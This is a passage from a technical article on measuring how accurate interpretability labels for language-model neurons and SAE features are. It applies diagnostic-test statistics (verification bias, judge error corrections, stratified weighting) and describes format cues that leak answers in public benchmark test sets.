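The paper explains why such a score can miss an explanation that is far too broad. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong wherever "2001" appears. If a share $n$ of the passages in a body of text contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is

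$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n .$$

If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random passages mentions it is about 0.5%. The rest of the time, the five passages contain nothing that could expose the error, and the explanation can get a perfect score. But if the researcher samples texts that fit the explanation, half of them should contain "2001", and the measured precision will be about 0.50.

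To see how often this happened, the researchers randomly selected 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron and used the first to test for false positives. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "vital" and "neglect". If the neuron did not activate on the listed word, the researchers counted a false positive.

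The second set was used to find misses. The researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the explanation. For a neuron with the explanation "color-related words", the words given to GPT-3.5 included "green" and "silver", but also "north", "opened" and "grandchildren".

The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. For explanations about spelling, they used a program instead of GPT-3.5, because the model has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

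Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. The neurons did not activate on more than a third of the words that fit their explanations, and half of the words that did activate them did not fit. The explanations were still informative, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero.

Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original score, so a higher score didn't indicate a better explanation. But all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation can't show whether an explanation that scored 0.8 is better than one that scored 0.2.

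Some errors had a clear cause. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they immediately followed "on", and it did not fire on days of the week without "on" in front. The explanation left out this context, which made it both too broad and too narrow. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Most misses involved words with no clear relation to the explanation, but these words often had something in common with each other, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

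The precision of 0.64 means something different from the lying label's 61.5%, because it counts each word on GPT-3.5's list equally, however rare, while the 61.5% reflects how often each kind of passage occurs in ordinary text. The audit also gives no specificity, which requires sentences that neither fit the explanation nor activate the neuron. The researchers collected only sentences that fit the explanation or activated the neuron.

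The same paper tested whether neurons affect the model's answers in the way their explanations suggest. In one kind of test, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words did far better, so the model did have neurons that affect these answers.

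### Finding near-miss passages

EleutherAI wrote in 2024 that random silent passages are a weak signal for precision. Features with similar directions in the SAE often respond to related text, so the group instead used passages that strongly activated a feature's ten nearest neighbours as the silent passages. Balanced accuracy dropped from over 80% to about chance, and recovered as the group used more distant neighbours.

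That drop is partly an artefact. Similar features often fire on the same passage, and EleutherAI didn't remove passages where the original feature was also active. A judge who correctly predicted activity on one of those would have lost a point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by using only passages where a similar feature fires and the feature under test is silent. The method still finds only confusions for which the SAE has a separate feature. If no other feature responds to written lies, the method may miss passages in which someone lies in a letter.

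Another approach is to search by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. The researcher can then look for silent passages close to the active ones, or close to the explanation, as EleutherAI suggested. This also works for neurons, which have no SAE direction. But it can miss errors that depend on the same word being used in a different sense. For example, "The bus stop closed" is a good test of the explanation "the word stop", but it is not close in meaning to "They don't stop here". Searching for the word "stop" would find it more easily.

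A language model can also write near misses by changing only one part of a passage. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for a neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that a "negligible impact" became a "drastic impact". The neuron was about as active on the new sentences as on the originals. These errors are misses, since the new sentences don't fit the explanation, and they suggest that the neuron responds to the size of a change, whether small or large. The researchers found errors involving opposites in at least six of 100 explanations that they inspected for misses.

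The same technique can test for false positives. EleutherAI suggested replacing an activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, to test whether an explanation picks out the right group of words. Its researchers were less hopeful about asking a model to write text that almost contains a concept, because they thought 2024 models did this unreliably.

Hard cases among the active passages are easier to find, because the researcher already has the activations and can sample passages at every activation level. If the threshold is above zero, some passages just below it will count as silent even though they closely resemble active ones. An error on one of these passages may reflect the choice of threshold more than a fault in the label.

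### How much harder passages lower the scores

The best recent measurements come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested the same explanations against random silent passages and against near misses. Its score is the probability that the judge rates a random active passage as more likely to activate the feature than a random silent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models. When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral judged them, the average score for ordinary SAEs fell from 0.79 on random silent passages to 0.68 on near misses. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Both drops are about a third of the margin above chance. They are smaller than the drop in EleutherAI's study, where scores fell to chance, perhaps because this study left out passages where the feature was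 active. The two studies also used different models, judges and scores, so the comparison is rough.

Harder passages can also change which method looks better. The paper proposes a new way to train SAEs, which first removes a single direction that dominates the model's internal state. It compares the 100 features in each SAE that matter most to the model's predictions. These are the results for two of the eight models when Mistral wrote the explanations and Qwen judged them:

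| Model and silent passages | Ordinary SAE | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, near misses | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.586 | 0.699 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, near misses | 0.625 | 0.621 |

The new method has a clear advantage in both models on random passages, but not on near misses. However, when Qwen writes the explanations and Mistral judges them, the advantage remains on near misses in both models, so the result also depends on the choice of explainer and judge. The ordinary SAE's score for Qwen-2.5-7B is higher on near misses than on random text, so passages that should be harder are not always harder.

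### The same sentence in another script

Test passages can be too easy in their language as well as their subject. Someone who reads the label "violent content" will probably assume it covers violent content in any language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change a sentence's script without changing its wording or meaning.

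Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and used each one in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The features came from Google's Gemma-3-27B, and their labels came from Neuronpedia. For each sentence, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. These two texts share a meaning but no wording or script, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to part of that meaning. Karne also dropped features whose labels described the form of the text instead of its subject.

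If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. Karne calls a failure to fire a miss, which treats the feature as the detector. If the explanation is instead used to predict when the feature fires, the same failure is a false positive, provided the label fits the sentence. The table shows how often the features failed to fire at four depths in the 62-layer model.

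| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed about four times as often on Serbian as on reworded English. They also failed 1.35 times as often on Serbian in Cyrillic script as on Serbian in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. The ratio between the scripts was almost the same with labels from a second language model.

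The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, which favours those languages. Karne therefore treats the Serbian failure rates as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer because neither was used to select the features. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on the skier's name and then stopped would count as a failure, although it would count as active in a test that checked whether it fired anywhere in the passage.

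Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text that are most common in the model's training data. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic. The order of the failure rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly and covers only three languages and models from one family.

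### Weighting the results for real use

Near misses may be rare in ordinary text, in which case the lying label's balanced accuracy of 0.775 would apply to few of the passages it is used on. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate a test on the population in which people will use it. This is a good reason to score near misses and random silent passages separately. If half of the silent passages were near misses and half were random, the label's combined specificity would be about 87.5%, which would be wrong both for ordinary text and for passages about dishonesty.

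The solution is to report each group, or stratum, separately and then weight the results. If $w_k$ is the share of silent passages that belong to stratum $k$ in the population of interest, and $s_k$ is the specificity measured there, then

$$\text{specificity} = \sum_k w_k s_k .$$

In ordinary text, 0.2% of the silent passages are about dishonesty. The label's specificity is 75% on those passages and 100% on the rest, which gives the original overall figure of 99.95%. If 40% of the silent passages in a set of court transcripts were about dishonesty, the same two measurements would give an overall specificity of 90%. The researcher can calculate overall sensitivity in the same way, by weighting the results for strong and weak active passages by how common each kind is.

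This assumes that specificity within a stratum stays the same across populations. Court passages about dishonesty may contain more outright lies than magazine articles about it, in which case the 75% would no longer be accurate. The researcher would then have to divide the stratum further or take new measurements.

A weighted average can also hide a group for which the label works badly. *Spectrum bias*, an article about what changes in patient mix mean for general practitioners, warns that studies tend to report averages over broad populations, which may be wrong for a patient's subgroup. With Karne's figures for layer 53, text that is 99% English and 1% Serbian Cyrillic would average a 7.6% failure rate, barely above the English rate. The rate for people who write in Serbian Cyrillic would still be 34.6%, so an auditor who cares about those users needs the separate figure.

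A researcher can weight the results only if they know how common each stratum is. They can easily count passages where the feature is silent but a similar feature fires by running the model over a large sample of text. Contrasting sentences written by a language model have no natural frequency, so they can show that a label is too broad, but not how often the error will occur in use.

Near misses also can't replace a large sample of ordinary text. Suppose the researcher tests 50 of the 997,000 silent passages that aren't about dishonesty and finds no false positives. If the label actually fit 1% of the 997,000, the researcher would still have a 61% chance of finding none. That 1% would be 9,970 false positives, about 20 times as many as in the near-miss group, and would lower the label's precision from 61.5% to 7%.

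## Checking passages where the feature is silent

Measuring whether a feature is active takes little compute, so a researcher can do it for every passage in a large body of text. Deciding whether a passage fits the label takes much more work, because a person or a language model has to read it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a study of neurons in image models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three paid raters label every image in their test set would cost about $600 for a single neuron and explanation.

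Many researchers save money by judging only the passages on which the feature is active. For the lying label, they would read 1,000 passages and skip 999,000, including all 500 in which someone is lying but the feature is silent.

Those 500 passages matter most to someone who uses the feature as a lie detector, because they contain the lies it misses. On the full million passages, the detector has 80% precision and 61.5% sensitivity. The rates below are for the detector unless otherwise noted.

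### Verification bias in medicine

When the reference standard is expensive, painful or risky, doctors often give it mainly to patients who test positive. A study that includes only the patients who received it has partial verification bias. It overestimates sensitivity because it leaves out many sick people whom the test missed, and underestimates specificity because it leaves out many healthy people whom the test correctly cleared.

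Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give an extreme example from a study of 1,366 children, which reported that pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix found during surgery, so the study included only children who had an operation. Surgeons rarely operate on a child who doesn't have this pain, and the children they sent home never entered the study. Among the children who remained, the pain was almost as common in those without appendicitis as in those with it, which made the symptom look useless for diagnosis.

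*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews three studies of a procedure that police officers use to judge whether someone has taken drugs. In two of them, only people who had failed the officers' evaluation received a toxicology test, so the studies did not check anyone who passed. A researcher who judges only passages where the feature is active is using the same design.

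Many cases can be hidden among the negatives. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test shows a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial also took biopsies from men with low levels. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that the trial found cancer in 17% of the men whose PSA was below 3 ng/ml.

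Differential verification bias occurs when patients who test negative get a different reference standard, and the two standards can disagree. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether adults with an injured elbow could fully straighten it. All 647 who could not do so had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray and the other 253 had only a later check for problems. The X-rays showed fractures in 3.5% of the 58, but the later check found problems in only 1.2% of the 253. Kohn and colleagues estimate that it missed about six fractures. Counting those six patients as correct negatives made both sensitivity and specificity too high. The bias can also make both rates too low if a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up.

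The same thing can happen with passages. Suppose a person reads the 1,000 active passages and finds the 800 lies, but uses a keyword search on the silent ones and finds only 200 of the 500 lies there. The detector's sensitivity would appear to be 80% instead of 61.5%.

### What each way of sampling can estimate

The rates a study can estimate depend on how it chooses its cases. Kohn and colleagues compare studies that select patients by disease, by test result, or by something unrelated to either, such as arriving at a hospital with chest pain. The table applies their comparison to passages.

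| Passages judged | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only | Yes | No | No |
| Active and silent, sampled separately | Yes | Only if the share of passages that are active is known | Only if the share of passages that are active is known |
| Fitting only | No | Yes | No |
| Fitting and non-fitting, sampled separately | Only if the share of passages that fit is known | Yes | Yes |
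| Random sample of all passages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A random sample can estimate everything, but it is inefficient when the feature is rarely active. A sample of 10,000 passages would contain about ten on which the lying feature is active, and the estimate of precision would depend on those ten.

Sampling by fit requires the researcher to find passages that fit the label without looking at the feature's activity, for example by having a language model write them. The resulting set doesn't show how common such passages are. Kohn and colleagues show how this can mislead readers, using a study that compared 63 patients who had an abscess near the spine with 126 who didn't. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had the three classic signs, so the study reported that 83% of patients with these signs have an abscess. That is true only if a third of similar patients have an abscess, the proportion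 the researchers had chosen. If one in 100 did, the figure would be about 9%.

Sampling active and silent passages separately is the most practical choice for interpretability. The only number this leaves out is the share of passages on which the feature is active, which the researcher can measure by running the model.

Judging labels only on active passages favors vague ones. Suppose "someone is speaking" fits all 1,000 passages on which the lying feature is active, while "someone is lying" fits 800. The vaguer label would score 100% and the more specific one 80%, even though "someone is speaking" also fits many silent passages. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues describe rating the most active inputs as perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation. They propose that any good score should fall when a label becomes too general, but a score based only on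 active passages does not.

### The ratings in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They looked closely at four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. For each feature, they took about 1,000 examples of text on which it was active and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description matched. The scale had four levels:

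| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The paper calls the result "specificity", which here, as in Anthropic's earlier study, means the detector's precision. Opus judged the text highly consistent with the descriptions where the features were strongly active, and its ratings fell as activation weakened. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

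Critics objected that naming a feature after its strongest examples is misleading. They read the paper's chart as showing that Opus rated the description irrelevant to the median text on which the bridge feature was active. If they are right, the label fits the text that activates the feature most strongly but poorly describes at least half of the text on which it fires.

Templeton and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argue that strong activations have the most effect on what the model does, and that very weak ones probably don't mean much. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can improve the ratings without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. This is a reasonable defence of the label as a description of strong activity. But a model could still use the weaker activity for something, and an auditor couldn't work out what from a label based on the strongest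 examples.

Ignoring weak activations also lowers a detector's sensitivity. In the lying example, the higher threshold raises precision from 80% to 91% but lowers sensitivity from 61.5% to 38%. A researcher who judged only active passages would see the gain in precision but miss the drop in sensitivity.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't measure sensitivity, which they found more difficult to measure rigorously because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. They add that a feature may represent something narrower than its description, in which case it won't respond reliably to text chosen to fit that description. As a basic check, they tested the feature on some very easy cases, the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and it was strongly active on all of them.

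The paper reports some hand tests on silent text. A feature for errors in code was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but silent on the same misspelling in ordinary English. This is good evidence against the label "spelling mistakes". It doesn't show how many coding errors the feature misses, and the paper notes that other features probably represent some of them.

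The four features are also atypical, because the researchers chose them for their straightforward meanings. They used the same scale on randomly chosen features, which scored significantly better than randomly chosen neurons, but that comparison also covers only active text. Rating silent passages would require a new scale, since a silent passage has no active words to highlight. Using different scales for active and silent passages would risk differential verification bias.

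### Correcting for the passages nobody judged

A researcher can estimate how many silent passages fit the label without judging every one. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for medical studies that verify the diagnosis of only some patients. It assumes that unverified patients with a given test result are like verified patients with the same result.

For a feature, let $N_1$ be the number of active passages and $N_0$ the number of silent ones. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the shares of the judged passages in each group that fit the label. Then

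$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f_1N_1}{f_1N_1+f_0N_0}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{(1-f_0)N_0}{(1-f_0)N_0+(1-f_1)N_1}.$$

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After the correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

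Now suppose a researcher judges all 1,000 passages on which the lying feature is active and finds 800 lies. If they judge no silent passages, they have found no misses, and sensitivity appears to be 100%. They then judge 10,000 silent passages chosen at random and find five lies. Without a correction, sensitivity is 800 out of 805, or 99.4%, which is hardly any better. But the 10,000 are only about 1% of the silent passages. Five in 10,000 implies about 500 in all 999,000, so the corrected figure is

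$$\frac{800}{800+0.0005\times 999{,}000} = 62\%.$$

This is close to the true 61.5%, but it depends on only five passages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%. Small differences in the number of lies found have a large effect:

| Lies found in 10,000 silent passages | Estimated lies in all silent passages | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 80% |
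| 5 | 500 | 62% |
| 8 | 799 | 50% |
| 11 | 1,099 | 42% |

A smaller sample would be almost useless. With 1,000 silent passages, there is a 61% chance of finding no lies, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. Finding one lie would lower the estimate to 44%, so no estimate between those two figures is possible.

Cronin and Vickers show that medical studies have the same problem. In their example with 40 biopsies after a normal scan, finding one cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a published study of a human papillomavirus test. The study found no misses, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have lowered this to 70%.

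The correction fails if the reason for checking someone is related to whether they are sick, for instance because a doctor noticed another symptom. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that the data can't show whether unrecorded reasons of this kind exist. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem more easily than doctors, because they can choose silent passages with a random number generator, which ensures that the choice is unrelated to what the check will find.

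Medical researchers sometimes check screening tests in a similar way. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* screened 290 children, then followed all 85 classed as at risk and the first 92 classed as low risk. It used the Begg-Greenes correction to account for the 113 it did not follow. Taking the first 92 is simpler than drawing a random sample, but it works only if the low-risk children who enrolled later were similar to them.

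Near-miss passages would badly violate the assumption of random sampling. A quarter of the 2,000 silent passages about dishonesty contain a lie. A researcher who treated these passages as a random sample of silent text would conclude that about 250,000 silent passages contain a lie and that the detector's sensitivity was 0.3%.

Near misses can still help if the researcher treats them as a separate group. Suppose the researcher judges 200 of the 2,000 passages about dishonesty and finds 50 lies. That implies 500 lies in the group and again gives a sensitivity of 62%, but the interval is now only about 56% to 68%. This estimate is far more precise than the one from 10,000 random passages and requires judging only a fiftieth as many. It assumes that the other 997,000 silent passages contain no lies, and checking this requires a separate random sample.

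In their crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, a more flexible version of this idea. They first use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and takes little compute to run, to estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept. They then pick images more often if both this estimate and the neuron's activation are unusually high. When they calculate the score, they give less weight to the kinds of image they picked more often, so that the result still describes the whole collection. Every image has some chance of being picked, so they can still find cases that SigLIP missed. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. They were estimating a correlation, which depends most on images that strongly activate the neuron. Someone who wanted to count misses would need to pick more images that seem to contain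 the concept but leave the neuron silent.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that a language model judges the 10,000 random silent passages, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Five of the passages contain a lie, and the judge will probably catch all five. But it will also wrongly flag about 2% of the other 9,995, or about 200 passages. In total it will flag about 205 passages, of which about five contain a lie.

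This makes the estimate of sensitivity far too low. The judge's answers imply that about 20,500 silent passages contain a lie, when the real number is 500. On the active passages, the judge would find 764 lies instead of 800. The detector's sensitivity would then appear to be 3.6%, when it is actually 61.5%. If the researcher had judged no silent passages, the estimate would have been 100%.

Human raters have the same difficulty. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, raters checking 10,000 silent passages would raise about 1,300 false alarms.

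There is a standard correction for a judge with known error rates, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If $\theta$ is the true share of passages that fit, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the share that the judge flags is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

The first term covers passages that fit and the second covers false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives

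$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models' answers. It shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in the lying example overstates rates below 29% and understates rates above it. It therefore finds too few lies among the active passages, where the true rate is 80%, and far too many among the silent ones, where the true rate is 0.05%.

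The correction works well for the active passages. The judge flags 76.4% of them, and the formula gives (0.764 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 80%. The result would still round to 80% if the researcher estimated the judge's specificity at 97.9% or 98.1% instead of 98%.

For the silent passages, the same small error is disastrous. The judge flags 205 of 10,000, so $p$ is 0.0205. These are the results for three assumptions about its specificity:

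| Assumed specificity of the judge | Corrected number of lies in 10,000 | Detector's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | −5.4 | Impossible |
| 98.0% | 5.4 | 60% |
| 98.1% | 16.1 | 33% |

Changing specificity by a tenth of a percentage point changes the number of false positives by about ten in 10,000 passages, and only five of those passages contain a lie. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero when they calculate a confidence interval. Doing that in the first row would return the detector's sensitivity to 100%, the value it would have if nobody had judged the silent passages.

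Even if the researcher knew the judge's specificity exactly, the corrected count would still have a margin of error of about 30 passages in either direction, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from sample to sample. In practice, the researcher also has to estimate the specificity from passages with known answers. Estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 75,000 passages that don't fit the label, so it would be easier to have a person read the original 10,000.

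Lee and colleagues' examples have much higher rates. With a judge that flags 30% of answers, they calculate that about 200 human-labelled examples can give an interval less than 0.1 wide. That is precise enough to be useful for a model that gets between 10% and 90% of its answers right, but not for a rate of 0.0005.

The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, can also cause trouble. It is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error, so Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected result. That is good advice, but a high J isn't enough for rare concepts. The correction still fails in the lying example, where the judge has a J of 0.93.

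Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates in one setting and using them in another. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models could make the worse one look better. For features, this means that a judge's specificity on "Arabic script" is weak evidence of its specificity on "someone is lying". Its specificity may also differ between active and silent passages, since a passage about a card trick is easier to mistake for a lie than a weather report is.

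Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't divide by J. The researcher carefully labels a random subset of the passages, then adjusts the estimate from that subset using the difference between the judge's answers on the subset and on the full set. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method was more stable than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge was poor. But it needs careful labels for some passages that fit, and a random subset of 1,000 silent passages has only a 39% chance of containing a lie.

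All these false alarms make the feature look worse than it is. A judge can also make the feature look better than it is, if it tends to miss the same cases as the feature. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 patients with severe coughing fits, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected ten of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. The usual reference standard, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, detected only eight. The genetic test detected five of those eight, so its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5% when measured against that standard. Similarly, if the lying feature and the judge both respond to blatant lies and overlook subtle ones, the researcher will count the subtle lies as passages where the feature was correctly silent.

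### Several judges or a second reading

Using more than one judge can reduce false alarms. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a passage counts as a lie only when at least two judges flag it, the number of false alarms among the 10,000 silent passages falls from about 200 to about 12. If all three must agree, it falls to less than one, and they still find about four of the five lies.

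But language models often misjudge the same passages. All three judges might mislabel a passage in which a character says something false by mistake. If half of the 200 false alarms come from passages like this, about 100 will remain however many judges the researcher adds.

Majority voting also doesn't account for how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' theorem to combine the raters' answers with a starting estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. With their 13% error rate and a starting estimate of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. In their tests, the Bayesian method did about as well as a majority vote when every image had the same starting estimate. When SigLIP supplied a separate estimate for each image, they needed about a fifth as many ratings. Most of the benefit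 therefore came from SigLIP's estimates, and any systematic errors in them will affect the result.

Latent class models do without a reference standard. They treat the truth as unknown and estimate it, along with each judge's error rates, from how often the judges agree. Three judges can give eight possible patterns of answers, just enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of passages that fit. The simplest version assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, so if all three judges wrongly label the same 100 passages as lies, the model will count them as real lies, and the detector's sensitivity will appear to be about 7%.

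More complex versions allow for related mistakes, but the researcher has to assume how the mistakes are related. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, reports that models with different assumptions can all fit the data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities, so the data alone can't show which model is right.

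The same review covers two simpler approaches. A panel of experts can decide each case, or the researcher can combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, such as "positive if any of them is positive". The rule must leave out the test under evaluation, so nobody should use the lying feature's activity to help decide whether a passage contains a lie.

For rare concepts, the most practical remedy is to have a person reread the passages that the judge flagged. This takes 205 readings instead of 10,000 and removes nearly all the false alarms. The person can also reread the 236 active passages that the judge did not flag, and will find that about 40 of them contain a lie. With both corrections, the detector's estimated sensitivity is about 63%, very close to the true figure.

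Epidemiologists call this discrepancy analysis, because it rechecks only the cases where the test and the reference standard disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say experts generally advise against it because it gives biased results. Since agreements are never rechecked, rereading can only increase agreement, and every change favours the feature. In the lying example the bias is small because the judge rarely misses a lie. If the judge caught only half of the lies in passages where the feature is silent, the estimate would be 76%.

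The researcher therefore needs to know how many lies the judge misses in silent passages. One way to estimate this is to mix in silent passages that a person has already confirmed contain lies, and count how many the judge flags. This is more efficient than rereading a random sample of the unflagged passages, which is unlikely to help because so few of them contain lies. The added passages should include the kinds of lie that the feature tends to miss, such as lies in letters, because a judge that does well on spoken lies may do worse on written ones.

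## Keeping the answer out of the test items

A judge can sometimes give the right answers without using the explanation. Suppose a test of the "lying" label highlights one word in every active passage and four in every silent one. A judge who noticed this could sort the passages perfectly without reading the label, so a perfect score would not be evidence that the label is accurate.

### Blinding and incorporation bias

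Medical researchers guard against a related problem by blinding, which means whoever decides if a patient has the disease doesn't know the result of the test under evaluation. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide as a test for heart failure. Two cardiologists decided which emergency patients had heart failure without seeing the hormone results, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

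This is incorporation bias, in which the index test helps to determine the reference standard. It makes both sensitivity and specificity too high. Pavlou and colleagues point out that even when the two tests are separate, a rater who knows the index test was positive may search the reference scan more carefully. Many studies don't give readers enough information to rule this out. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found only two that gave any information about blinding. In ten of the 18, the reference standard included a second blood test that also served as a comparison.

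Software measures a feature's activation, so a judge's opinion can't affect the reference standard. But the answer can leak to the judge, because the software also uses the activations to decide where each passage begins and which words to highlight. The judge may then be able to tell from a passage's format whether the feature was active.

### Three cues in public test sets

Chen looked for such leaks in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, delphi, SAEBench and the neuron data that OpenAI released in 2023. Chen scored the test items with simple rules that use only each token's position, any marks on it and which passage it belongs to. These rules, which Chen calls explanation-free, have no access to the explanation or the words of the passage.

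The first cue is the number of marked tokens in a fuzzing test. In an active passage, Neuronpedia's software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. A silent passage has no activations, so the software marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the 30% rule leaves unmarked, so silent passages tend to get more marks than active ones.

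Suppose that in every active passage the "stop" feature has an activation of 8 on "stop" and 1 on the next word. The software marks only "stop" in these passages, because 1 is less than 30% of 8. But it counts both tokens as active, so every silent passage gets two marks. In the stored runs for GPT-2 small, active passages had 1.9 marks on average and silent ones had 3.6.

The second cue is the position of the strongest activation. Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the peak falls in the middle. In 91.3% of active passages, the peak is on the ninth token. Fuzzing therefore almost always marks the middle token of an active passage. It rarely marks the middle token of a silent passage, because the software resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, and the positions it then picks seldom include the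 middle.

The third cue is the order of the passages. For each neuron, OpenAI's files list the five highest-activating passages first, then the random passages.

### Scores without the explanation

Chen's best-known result uses the first cue. The count rule labels a passage silent if it has exactly *n* marks and active otherwise. It labels every silent passage correctly and is wrong only on the roughly 6% of active passages that have *n* marks. Across 500 GPT-2 features and 1,001 stored runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same runs using the explanations.

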